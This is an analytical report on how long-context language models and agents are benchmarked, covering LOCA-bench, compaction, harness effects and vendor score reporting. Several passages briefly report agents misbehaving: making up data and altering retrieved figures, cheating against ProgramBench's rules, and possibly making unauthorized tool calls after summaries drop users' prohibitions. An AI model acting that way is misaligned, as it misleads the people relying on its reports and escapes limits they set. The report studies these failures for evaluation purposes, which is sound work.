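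Free-text answers avoid this problem but are difficult to grade. ROUGE, a common measure, counts the wording that a summary shares with a reference summary. On legal cases at 128K tokens, GPT-4o scored 23.8 on ROUGE and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.7. When Yen and colleagues had GPT-4o check the summaries claim by claim, GPT-4o scored 53.5 and Llama scored 38.8. GPT-4o was grading its own summaries as well as Llama's, although human checks of the method showed strong agreement.

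Real-document tests are also small for the number of distinctions people draw from them. LongBench Pro has 1,500 questions but only five for each combination of task, language and length. On XL-DocBench, Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 2.5 points, which is about 1.4 standard errors assuming the two results are independent, so the lead could easily be chance. LongSocialBench's 1,462 questions come from 94 discussions, so one unusually confusing discussion can affect many questions.

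Low scores can also reflect how the designers chose the questions. The XL-DocBench team discarded questions that were too easy, which reduced the set from 2,104 to 1,519. The benchmark's top score of 44.0 therefore does not mean that a model would fail on more than half of a company's ordinary questions about its own documents.

Qin and colleagues propose combining real text with the control of a synthetic test by keeping the question and its evidence fixed and varying the text around them. LURCH already marks the evidence for every question, so researchers could use it to measure how much the surrounding text lowers the score.

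## Agents that accumulate long contexts

An agent gathers its input as it works, whereas someone who asks a model about a contract supplies the whole text at once. To list the products running low in an online shop, an agent might ask a tool for the first 100 products, read the result, ask for the next 100, and later write a spreadsheet. The software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory is called the harness. The simplest harness keeps every request and result in the context until the task ends.

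An agent has to decide what to read and when it has read enough, and it can fail by never opening the email that contains the answer. Its context also fills up with its own guesses and mistakes, and with results that later actions have made out of date.

The model also processes the history again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the context reaches 100,000 tokens after 50 steps, but over the whole task the model has taken in

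2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens.

Providers reduce the cost by storing the KV cache between steps and charging less for cached tokens. When Belcak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 500 software-repair tasks, its input was 20 million new tokens and 420 million cached ones.

### LOCA-bench

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested agents on 15 office tasks, such as checking invoices and compiling an exam timetable from emails and a course website. They built local imitations of services such as email, Google Calendar and the BigQuery database, which a program can fill with any amount of content. The instructions stay the same while the environment grows from 8K to 256K tokens. A script measures the environment's size by calling the tools, collecting all the output an agent would need to read, and counting the tokens.

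Each length has 75 runs, covering five versions of each task. A run succeeds only if the agent leaves the files and services in exactly the right state. These are the success rates for the three proprietary models.

| Environment | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 96.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 |
| 16K | 84.0 | 70.7 | 57.3 |
| 32K | 84.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| 64K | 65.3 | 52.0 | 36.0 |
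| 96K | 45.3 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| 128K | 34.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| 256K | 14.7 | 21.3 | 17.3 |

The scores of four open-weight models fell even further, from 69–79% at 8K to 3–7% at 256K. With a threshold of 85% of the 8K score, the effective length is 32K for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16K for the other two proprietary models.

Truncation may have lowered Claude's score in the 256K environments. Its window was 200,000 tokens, and the harness cut off the oldest text whenever the history grew longer than that. The model then repeated tool calls to recover the lost text. Its average run in these environments took in 1.5 million tokens of tool output, about six times the size of the environment. The open-weight models had windows of 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, so truncation may have lowered their scores too.

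However, truncation does not explain most of Claude's decline. At 96K its average history was 173,000 tokens, which still fit in the window, and its success rate had already fallen by half. Some longer runs would have overflowed, but probably too few to account for a loss of 50 points.

The other two models left most of their context windows unused. Gemini 3 Flash accepts about 1.05 million tokens, and its average history in the 256K environments was 142,000, or 13% of that. GPT-5.2 averaged 158,000 of its 400,000. Both took in only about half as much tool output as the environment contained. Reading less is sometimes fine, because an agent can filter records with a database query instead of reading them all. But the number of tool calls barely changed between 96K and 256K, and Zeng and colleagues found runs that had stopped too early, which a larger window would not have helped.

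The benchmark keeps the instructions fixed, but the amount of work can grow with the environment. An environment with more courses can also have more exams to enter in the timetable, and one wrong entry fails the run. As with the 40 leases, even a low error rate per entry makes a mistake likely in a long list. LOCA-bench therefore measures how agents handle bigger jobs, which is what a deployer needs to know, but unlike the masking experiment, it does not isolate the effect of context length.

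### What went wrong in long runs

Zeng and colleagues describe four kinds of failure that they rarely saw in short contexts, each with an example:

- **Incomplete reasoning.** An agent compiling an exam timetable used the announcements on the course website and ignored the exams announced by email.
- **Forgotten instructions.** The task said to keep the column names in an existing file. The agent created a new file and changed "A_conversion %" to "A_conversion_pct".
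- **Early stopping.** An agent looking for certain products fetched the first 100, found none that qualified and stopped. The shop had more than 200.
- **Altered facts.** An agent retrieved a vibration reading of 1.61 for a factory machine, then wrote 2.46 in its code. The normal range was 0.5 to 2.0, so the final report listed a healthy machine as faulty.

The frequency of each kind was not reported, so the examples show what can happen but not what a deployer should expect most often.

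These errors matter more when an agent works without supervision. A person who asks a chatbot about the machine can check the reading before acting on it, but an unattended agent might order a repair or shut the machine down. Early stopping is particularly hard to notice because an empty list of products looks the same whether the agent checked the whole shop or less than half of it. The forgotten instruction in the example was about column names, but an agent could equally forget an instruction not to delete anything without asking.

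### Results on later models

Newer models do much better on LOCA-bench. At 256K, MiniMax M2.1 succeeded in 5.3% of runs and its successor, M3, in 49.3%, according to published results collected in *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026). Both used a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. M3 has a one-million-token window, compared with 200,000 for M2.1, but it is also better in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the larger window contributed.

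Lin and colleagues also tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max with four ways of managing its history. This table shows the percentage of successful runs.

| How the harness manages history | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces old history with summaries | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Removes old history but lets the agent search it | 88.0 | 66.7 |
| Lets the agent call tools from its own code | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| Scroll (code plus a searchable, indexed history) | 89.3 | 86.7 |

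When the environment doubled in size, Qwen3.8-Max lost 21 points with summaries but only 4 when it could call tools from code. An agent that works this way can write a short program that goes through every page of a product catalogue, keeps the records in the program's memory and prints only the products that are low in stock. Most of the text never enters the context, and the loop makes it harder for the agent to stop after the first page.

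Scroll is Lin and colleagues' own system. At 256K, it beat plain code by one run out of 75, so nearly all of the improvement came from letting the agent write code.

*Beyond Memory* (2026) reports similar gains from a different method, in which the agent keeps an explicit record of its task's current state and unmet requirements. Success rates on three models stayed broadly stable from 96K to 256K. At 256K, they were 11 to 16 percentage points above the best alternative, or 8 to 12 more successful runs out of 75.

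These comparisons show that agents need not decline as steeply as they did in the first LOCA-bench results. The comparisons do not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so they do not show how much the leading models of late 2026 still decline.

### Compaction and selective reading

Belcak and colleagues go further and question whether models need long contexts at all. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with two techniques that keep the context short.

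The first is compaction, which replaces a long working history with a short summary so the task can continue. In one of their settings, the harness prompts the model to summarize its state when the conversation reaches 36,000 tokens. The harness then starts a new conversation with the original task and the summary, where the agent continues the task. The total context limit is 48,000 tokens.

They found that the best summaries were briefs for the remaining work. These contained a near-verbatim copy of the task, the agent's current activity and next steps, and whatever it would need later, such as a plan and a list of conditions for finishing. Summaries that gave equal weight to everything so far worked poorly.

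The second technique, selective reading, is for long documents. The harness stores the document as a file, and the agent searches it for relevant words and reads a few thousand characters around each match. To translate a sentence from Kalamang, for example, one agent searched a grammar of about a million characters for a word in the sentence and read 36 lines around the match.

On six benchmarks of long tasks, including software repair, Wikipedia research and customer service, compaction changed Claude's accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 points and GPT's by between −3.3 and +4.4. For each model, accuracy fell by more than two points in at most five of the 22 combinations of benchmark and context limit. When the harness compacted the history after every action, Claude scored 70.2 on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.0 with the full history, and GPT's score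 fell from 84.4 to 82.4.

Selective reading changed Claude's accuracy by −0.4 to +40.0 points and GPT's by +1.0 to +30.9 points across seven benchmarks with long inputs.

| Test | Claude, full input | Claude, selective | GPT, full input | GPT, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| Artificial Analysis's long-context test | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| RULER, 256K and 500K | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
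| Needle in a haystack, 16K to 500K | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |

The largest gains are misleading as evidence against long contexts, because the study compared an agent that could search the whole text with a model that had probably received only part of it. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 200,000-token window, which is too small for any of the RULER inputs or the longest needle tests. The study gives the window for GPT's full-input runs as 272,000 tokens, about a quarter of what the model accepts. That would explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 65.5 on RULER when the older GPT-5.4 scored 95.4 at 320K in Sandlund's tests.

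Artificial Analysis's test is a fairer comparison because its documents average about 100,000 tokens and fit in both models' context windows. Selective reading raised Claude's score by 19 points, which is too much to be chance on 100 questions. It raised GPT's score by only one point, which could be chance. GPT, the newer model, apparently had little trouble using the full text, so the main benefit of selective reading for it was the lower cost.

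That benefit can be large, because each generated token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. A longer context takes up more memory, so the same chips can serve fewer users at once. Belcak and colleagues estimate large savings for Claude and GPT by assuming that both behave like the three open-weight models whose costs they measured. Customers who pay list prices might not see these savings. GPT's bill for SWE-bench Verified rose from $168 to $203 under the tightest limit because the model wrote more.

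The study's evidence on long tasks is also weaker than its title, *You don't need long context*, suggests. On most of these benchmarks, the median history without compaction was between 7,000 and 32,000 tokens, so the typical task finished within a 48,000-token limit without compaction. The results show that most such tasks did not need a large window, but they provide little evidence about tasks that would fill one.

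Some weaker models performed worse with a small context. Under a 16,000-token limit, Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6% on SWE-bench Verified, mostly because it wrote so much that it made little progress between compactions. Four other open-weight models lost 4 to 13 points.

### What summaries leave out

Compaction must eventually fail on some tasks. In one example, an agent has a tool that tosses a coin and reports the result, and the agent may later have to report the result of one particular toss. Each toss doubles the number of possible sequences, so a summary of limited length eventually cannot record every result. Belcak and colleagues, who give this example, propose saving every message and letting the agent search the record, so that it can read its history selectively, as it would any other document.

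This works when the agent knows what to look for. An agent that has to report the 40th toss can search for it. But if a summary leaves out the instruction "do not change the payment code", nothing prompts the agent to search for it.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that summaries often omit such instructions. They ran several models in a coding harness called OpenCode, which explicitly asks for a summary that includes constraints that should persist, then replaces the whole history, including the original task, with that summary. One benchmark, ProgramBench, has three rules against cheating: the agent may not copy the program it is meant to rebuild, use the internet, or base its work on the original. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Each summary builds on the previous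 one, so a rule that disappears rarely comes back.

The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and the older GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

The study also covered 44 real coding sessions in which people had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary omitted 19% of these instructions overall. It omitted 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent should leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but those files usually contain no trace of a prohibition.

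A deployer would not see this loss in ordinary benchmark scores. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, task scores were about the same whether the harness compacted the context at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, although this is based on only two runs per task. Saving the full history to disk did not raise scores for any model.

The study does not show that missing rules caused agents to misbehave. On ProgramBench, cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules cannot have started it. An agent that was already breaking a rule may also have been less likely to include that rule in the summary. Still, *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that an agent that loses a user's constraints may make unauthorized tool calls, disclose information it was told to withhold, or skip a required check.

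The simplest way to protect rules is to keep them outside the summary. Belcak and colleagues' harness repeats the original task word for word after each compaction, which preserves any rules in the task but not instructions that the user adds later. The system in *Folio* (Ruan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) records the user's stated requirements verbatim and shows them to the agent in every turn.

### Searchable notes in Codex

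OpenAI introduced a related method in its coding product, Codex, with the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an earlier fix failed. With the new feature, Astra keeps notes that carry over between context windows, instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. It can also search the earlier windows for a requirement or test result that it did not write down. At launch the feature was experimental and users had to switch it on, but OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

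OpenAI's announcement does not compare results with and without the feature, and the evidence from other systems is mixed. A search tool alone added little for Qwen3.8-Max on LOCA-bench, and a saved history did not help the models in Salle and colleagues' tests. Scroll did much better, but its agent could also process its history with code. If the agent writes a user's prohibitions in its notes, it will see them without having to search, so the notes may help it follow them more than the search does.

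### Measuring the window or the whole system

For agents, the whole system is the right thing to measure, because the same model can do much better or worse depending on its harness. On LOCA-bench at 128K, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 34.0% of runs with the simple loop and 49.3% when Anthropic's own implementation let it call tools from code. In Anthropic's Claude Agent framework, which has more features, it succeeded in only 26.7%. The agent delegated work to copies of itself without giving them the tools they needed, used up much of its context, and eventually made up some of the data.

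Ruan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in five harnesses on 75 LOCA-bench tasks. It solved 49 in SoL-Pi, 54 in their own software with ordinary summaries, 57 in Codex, 59 in Claude Code and 66 in Folio. Folio's designers ran the test, and its seven-task lead over Claude Code could be chance, but the full range from 49 to 66 is harder to dismiss. The context window is unlikely to explain these differences, because the model was the same each time.

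A good harness does not make up for a weak model, either. When Lin and colleagues tested six models in Scroll, success rates at 256K ranged from 22.7% for a small Qwen model to 86.7% for Qwen3.8-Max. A score is therefore a poor guide to performance when the model or the harness changes.

Differences between harnesses may also explain why *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more optimistic conclusion than Zeng and colleagues. It reported "remarkable long-context robustness" in coding agents tested on projects described as 10,000 to one million tokens long. The median project had 5,800 lines, or about 58,000 tokens by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. In 90% of the tests, the agent started with only a short description of the project and a list of its files. It could search the code, and the harness began compressing inactive files when the context was 40% full. The agents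 therefore seldom had to hold a large project in context, which partly explains their robustness.

An agent still needs a window large enough to hold its working material. On LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 wasted much of its effort re-reading text that had dropped out of its window, and Qwen 3 Coder Next was nearly useless with a 16,000-token window. Once the window is large enough, the choice of tools and the handling of old history probably matter more than a larger window.

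SPEC took a similar position on processors when it chose to test the chip, memory and compiler together. Deployers can likewise test the model in the harness they plan to use, on tasks long enough to trigger several compactions. They should include a few prohibitions at the start and check whether the agent still obeys them at the end, because an agent whose summary omits them can still finish the task and pass every other check.

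## What vendors report and what deployers receive

A deployer seldom runs a model in the configuration behind its published figures. The vendor may have tested it in a different harness, or may sell it through an app with tighter limits. Vendors disclose many of these differences, though often in a footnote or a price table. Users report others, but their complaints rarely establish the cause.

### Served limits in apps and on private machines

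Google advertises that its AI Pro and Ultra plans have a context window of up to one million tokens, which it equates to 1,500 pages of text or 30,000 lines of code. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, June 2026) reported complaints that the Gemini chat app fell far short of this. One user on X wrote that the app could take in a huge file with the first message, but that its memory of the conversation then shrank to about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages, after which it forgot earlier instructions and code. Reddit users had raised the problem the month before. Simons asked Google about the gap but had received no reply when the article came out.

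This is weak evidence for the 16,000-token figure because it comes from one user, who could not see how much of the conversation Google's software passed to the model. The app may have dropped or summarized old messages, which would make the served length shorter than advertised. Or it may have sent everything to a model that failed to use it, in which case the effective length was the problem. Some Reddit users got the full window in AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, which suggests that the app was at fault. A subscriber could check by giving the app a random code word, adding 20,000 tokens of other text and asking for the word. If the app fails and AI Studio succeeds with the same conversation, the app is losing the text.

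Other vendors have also offered one model with several limits. These examples come from Willison's log.

| Date | Model | Ordinary limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Who could use the higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 128,000 | 1,000,000 | Users in a limited preview |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | 200,000 | More than 1,000,000 | Customers selected by Anthropic |
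| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Not offered in ChatGPT | 1,047,576 | API customers |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | API customers who had bought at least $400 of credit |

An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's own software call the model directly. A ChatGPT subscriber who read about GPT-4.1's context window could not use that model in the chat app. A model may also behave differently in an app and an API that offer it under the same name. OpenAI notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is slightly different from the one in its API, and warns that its test results may differ slightly from ChatGPT's output because the system prompts and tools differ.

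Deployers who run an open model themselves can raise the limit if they have enough memory. Willison found that a default setting was truncating his Qwen model's input. He raised the limit to 80,000 tokens, which nearly exhausted his Mac's 64 gigabytes of memory. The Qwen team estimates that one million tokens need at least 120 gigabytes, even for the smaller of the two models in that release. It also warns that accuracy may fall beyond 262,144 tokens unless the deployer uses the team's own version of the serving software. Another developer ran the same model on 120,000 tokens with a more powerful Mac, which took 350 seconds to read them.

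Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, wrote in January 2025 that every model seemed to get confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens and stopped following its instructions. He said this was perhaps his users' most common problem. His account carries more weight than a single complaint because it draws on many users and several models, but he gave no measurements, and the models he named, such as GPT-4o, are long out of date.

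### Stated and effective knowledge cutoffs

Vendors also state a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end. Artificial Analysis lists April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out on September 3. The stated date is a limit, like the context window, and the training data may cover the last few months before it much less thoroughly than earlier ones. People keep writing about an event for years, so data collected in April contain relatively little about March. A web page may also have been out of date already when it was collected.

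An effective cutoff can be defined in the same way as an effective context length. It is the latest month for which the model, without web search, correctly answers at least a chosen share of questions about that month's events, provided it also does so for every earlier month tested. Suppose a model with a stated cutoff of April correctly answers 85% of questions about the previous October, 60% about January and 20% about April. Its effective cutoff lies between October and January if the threshold is 80%, and between January and April if it is 50%.

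On Google's developer forum, a user complained in *The 2026 Stability Crisis* that outdated knowledge made Gemini 3.5 Flash "act like a chatbot from the past". The complaint doesn't show whether the model's knowledge ended before the stated date or the stated date was itself old. Testing the model's knowledge month by month would tell which. The tester should use the product the deployer plans to use, because a chat app with web search can hide an old cutoff that an API customer without a search tool would notice.

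### Surcharges on long inputs

Vendors' price lists are stronger evidence than most of their other claims, because customers can check them against their bills. The lists show that vendors charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, and that several have raised both prices when a prompt passed a set length. Filling a model's context window has therefore often cost more per token than using part of it. These are the prices per million tokens according to Willison and CostBench's *All Google Gemini API Plans & Pricing* (2026).

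| Model | Threshold (tokens) | Input / output up to threshold | Input / output above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200,000 | $1.25 / $10 | $2.50 / $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025 | 200,000 | $3 / $15 | $6 / $22.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200,000 | $2 / $12 | $4 / $18 |

The higher prices apply to the whole prompt and not only to the tokens above the threshold, so a small excess can be expensive. In April 2025, Willison sent Gemini 2.5 Pro the code of one of his programs along with a discussion of a planned change. The prompt came to 202,680 tokens, and the model produced 12,319 tokens of reasoning and answer. At the prices in the table, the request would have cost 69 cents. If he had cut 2,680 tokens from the prompt, it would have cost 37 cents. (Willison, who was using a free preview, estimated 63 cents, apparently by combining the higher input price with the lower output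 price.)

These surcharges partly reflect the higher cost of serving long contexts, but vendors have been dropping them. By March 2026, Anthropic charged its standard price across the full million-token window for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Google still charged more above 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI above 272,000 for GPT-5.4. According to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon has the same per-token price at any prompt length. Google Cloud's price list gives a single input price for Gemini 4 Neon, $3 per million tokens. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gives $10 for input and $50 for output and mentions no surcharge. Launch posts may omit such conditions, but customers with very long inputs can check the full price list.

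Removing a surcharge does not always make a model cheaper. Puter lists Argon at $2 for input and $10 for output through November 30, and at $4 and $20 from December 1. The later input rate applies to every Argon prompt and equals the rate that applied only to long prompts on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Price per token and cost per task

The price per token is a headline specification with the same weakness as clock speed, because the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how many of them the provider can read from its cache. In the earlier example of an agent that takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each, the model has already processed 2.45 million of the 2.55 million input tokens. At Gemini 4 Neon's prices, reading those tokens again would cost $7.35 at the ordinary rate and $0.37 at the cached rate of $0.15 per million.

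GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 have identical token prices, but Willison quotes Artificial Analysis's finding at Astra's launch that Astra cost less than half as much per task as Fable 5 for the same score on an index of coding-agent tests.

Astra's cost per task relative to OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is just as hard to predict from the price list. Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as Sol's, but at maximum effort the two models cost about the same per task on the coding index. On the broader Intelligence Index, Astra cost 75% more per task, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. If the mix of input, output and cached tokens was similar, Astra used about 40% as many tokens as Sol on the coding tasks and 70% as many on the broader set, which a deployer could only find out by running the tasks.

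### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The same model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's default harness.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to work out the goal and the rules by exploring, then finish each level in as few actions as possible. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

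The dispute over settings began with the previous model. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, but it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

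OpenAI reran the test, retaining the reasoning and using compaction instead of deletion. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%. It argued that its settings were the realistic ones, because it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

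ARC Prize then ran Astra both ways on games it does not publish in full. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the score and total cost at each effort setting. ARC Prize's "Provider Adapter" harness uses OpenAI's two settings.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, standard (nearest $100) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
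| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harness mattered more than the effort setting. With no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The token price was again a poor guide to total cost. It was the same for all 12 runs, but the most expensive run cost almost three times as much as the cheapest. Runs with less reasoning usually cost more, probably because a model that had not understood a game needed more turns.

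ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it gives every provider the same minimal interface. The model has all the information it needs to solve each game, but it must decide what to write in its notes. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It accepts that it is also legitimate to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it, as the Provider Adapter does.

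The worst problem was how OpenAI presented the score. Its launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra had run in OpenAI's own harness and the other two models in the standard one. TNW, which had repeated the comparison with Sol in its launch coverage, later pointed out that the like-for-like figures were 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

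A good harness may also erase Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5, which is more than 32 points in the standard harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software. Strands Agents has an interest in showing that harnesses matter, but if the result holds, both models can get nearly everything right with suitable software.

The standard result is more useful to a deployer choosing between models because it still shows differences between them. The 99.9% result is a better guide for a deployer who has already chosen Astra and will use OpenAI's recommended settings, which are available to any developer. A deployer who uses several vendors' models through generic software that discards reasoning may get performance closer to the lower figure. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes between the two harnesses, much as SPEC separates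 base and peak results.

Neither score predicts how well Astra does office work. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. In the same launch post, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of workflows in business software.

### The maximum at any effort

OpenAI reports the best score across effort settings for every test in its launch post, not only MRCR. The note below the tables reads, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." On ARC-AGI-3, the best result came from the high setting, not max. According to TNW, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, the max-effort score in ARC Prize's table. OpenAI seems to have switched to the setting with the better score.

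With this method, the scores in one column can come from different settings, so a customer might not be able to match them all with a single setting. Taking the maximum also favors lucky results. Suppose a model performs equally well under five settings, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will average about 2.3 points above the true score.

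Artificial Analysis publishes a result for every setting, which is more useful to a buyer. These are its figures for Astra on the current Intelligence Index.

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index (millions) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 |
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 |

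A customer who keeps the default setting gets the model that scores 52. Raising the setting from high to max adds two points but more than doubles the output tokens and the waiting time.

Prompts can also differ between the test and a deployer's product. For FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra instructions similar to those it sends in Codex, such as to follow the project's conventions and avoid creating too many test files. OpenAI did not tune the prompt to the test, but an API customer who leaves out such instructions may get worse code.

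### Revised scores and independent results

The figures in OpenAI's launch post for Astra also changed after the launch. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the post and found changes to five metrics. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, a result obtained at a reasoning level OpenAI does not sell.

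OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical, describing rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves as "benchmaxxing" and noting that OpenAI's system card did not even give the number of items in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI considered late changes routine but wanted companies to explain each revision. The archived copies prove that the scores changed, but not why. Some of the changes also favored Anthropic's models.

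A vendor can also test a different model from the one it releases. TNW reports that critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version, and that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results.

Independent tests can reveal declines that a vendor's chosen tests miss. The only long-context results OpenAI reported for Astra were near-perfect MRCR scores, but Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor on long-context reasoning, according to TNW. A small drop could be chance, but the result gives buyers another reason not to treat MRCR as a general measure of long-context work.

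Google faced doubts from its own staff when it unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026), employees had found that the model's performance on real work did not always match its benchmark scores. Google stood by the model.

Employees who use a model at work are well placed to notice its faults, and they have little to gain from criticizing their employer's product. But from their impressions alone, we can't tell how large a gap is or how many kinds of work it affects. Google's defense is weak evidence too, since any company would defend its new flagship. Both accounts could be true, because a model can improve on most benchmarks and still get worse at particular jobs, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. Google could settle the question by having staff blindly grade Argon and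 its predecessor on the same work tasks.

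## Evaluation rules that resist inflated specifications

A vendor that chooses the length, task, harness and settings after seeing the results can usually find a combination that makes its model look better than it is. Evaluation rules remove some of these choices or require the vendor to disclose them. Each rule prevents only one kind of inflation, so the rules work best together. Several are already used in database and AI hardware testing, where competing vendors have had years to look for loopholes.

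### A score at every length

The most useful rule for long contexts is to publish scores at a fixed series of input lengths, from a short baseline up to the advertised maximum, with the number of trials at each length. Vendors then cannot present the size of the context window as evidence of performance, or report only the length at which their model does best.

The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry group, has a similar rule for its database tests, which companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Oracle have helped write. Its TPC-H benchmark measures how quickly a system answers business questions from a large database. The TPC includes the database size in the score's name, "QphH@Size", and considers comparisons between different sizes misleading (TPC, 2022). A language model's score could include its input length in the same way, as in "84 at 256K".

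RULER and HELMET report scores by input length, and OpenAI does so for MRCR. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* measures speed the same way, with inputs of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens.

A vendor can follow this rule and still mislead buyers by choosing an easy task, such as finding one fact planted in a long text, on which the score stays near 100 at every length. The unit of length can also mislead, because different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis avoids this problem in its speed figures by counting every model's output with one OpenAI tokenizer.

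### The task and threshold behind an effective length

Anyone who states an effective length should also state the task, the scoring method and the threshold. Otherwise, a seller can report 512K and a critic 32K for the same set of answers. RULER and NoLiMa both specify all three.

Vendors often do not even identify the test they used. In *HELM Long Context*, Mai and Attia (2025) collected the long-context results developers had published for 11 models and found that they were not comparable. Google had tested Gemini 2.0 on an internal version of MRCR that outsiders could not run. Meta had not specified which needle test it used for Llama 4, and Amazon had published no long-context results for Nova Premier.

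The remaining loophole is choosing the threshold after seeing the scores. On RULER, a slightly lower threshold would have doubled several models' effective lengths. Someone other than the vendor should therefore set the threshold before the test.

### Default and tuned results together

Under this rule, a vendor that publishes a tuned result must put the default result next to it, as SPEC requires for base and peak scores. A buyer could then see that a score like Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness.

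The MLPerf benchmarks measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes a Closed division, which restricts changes to the model so that hardware and software can be compared fairly, and an Open division, which allows more freedom. For buyers of language models, Artificial Analysis similarly publishes a score for each effort setting.

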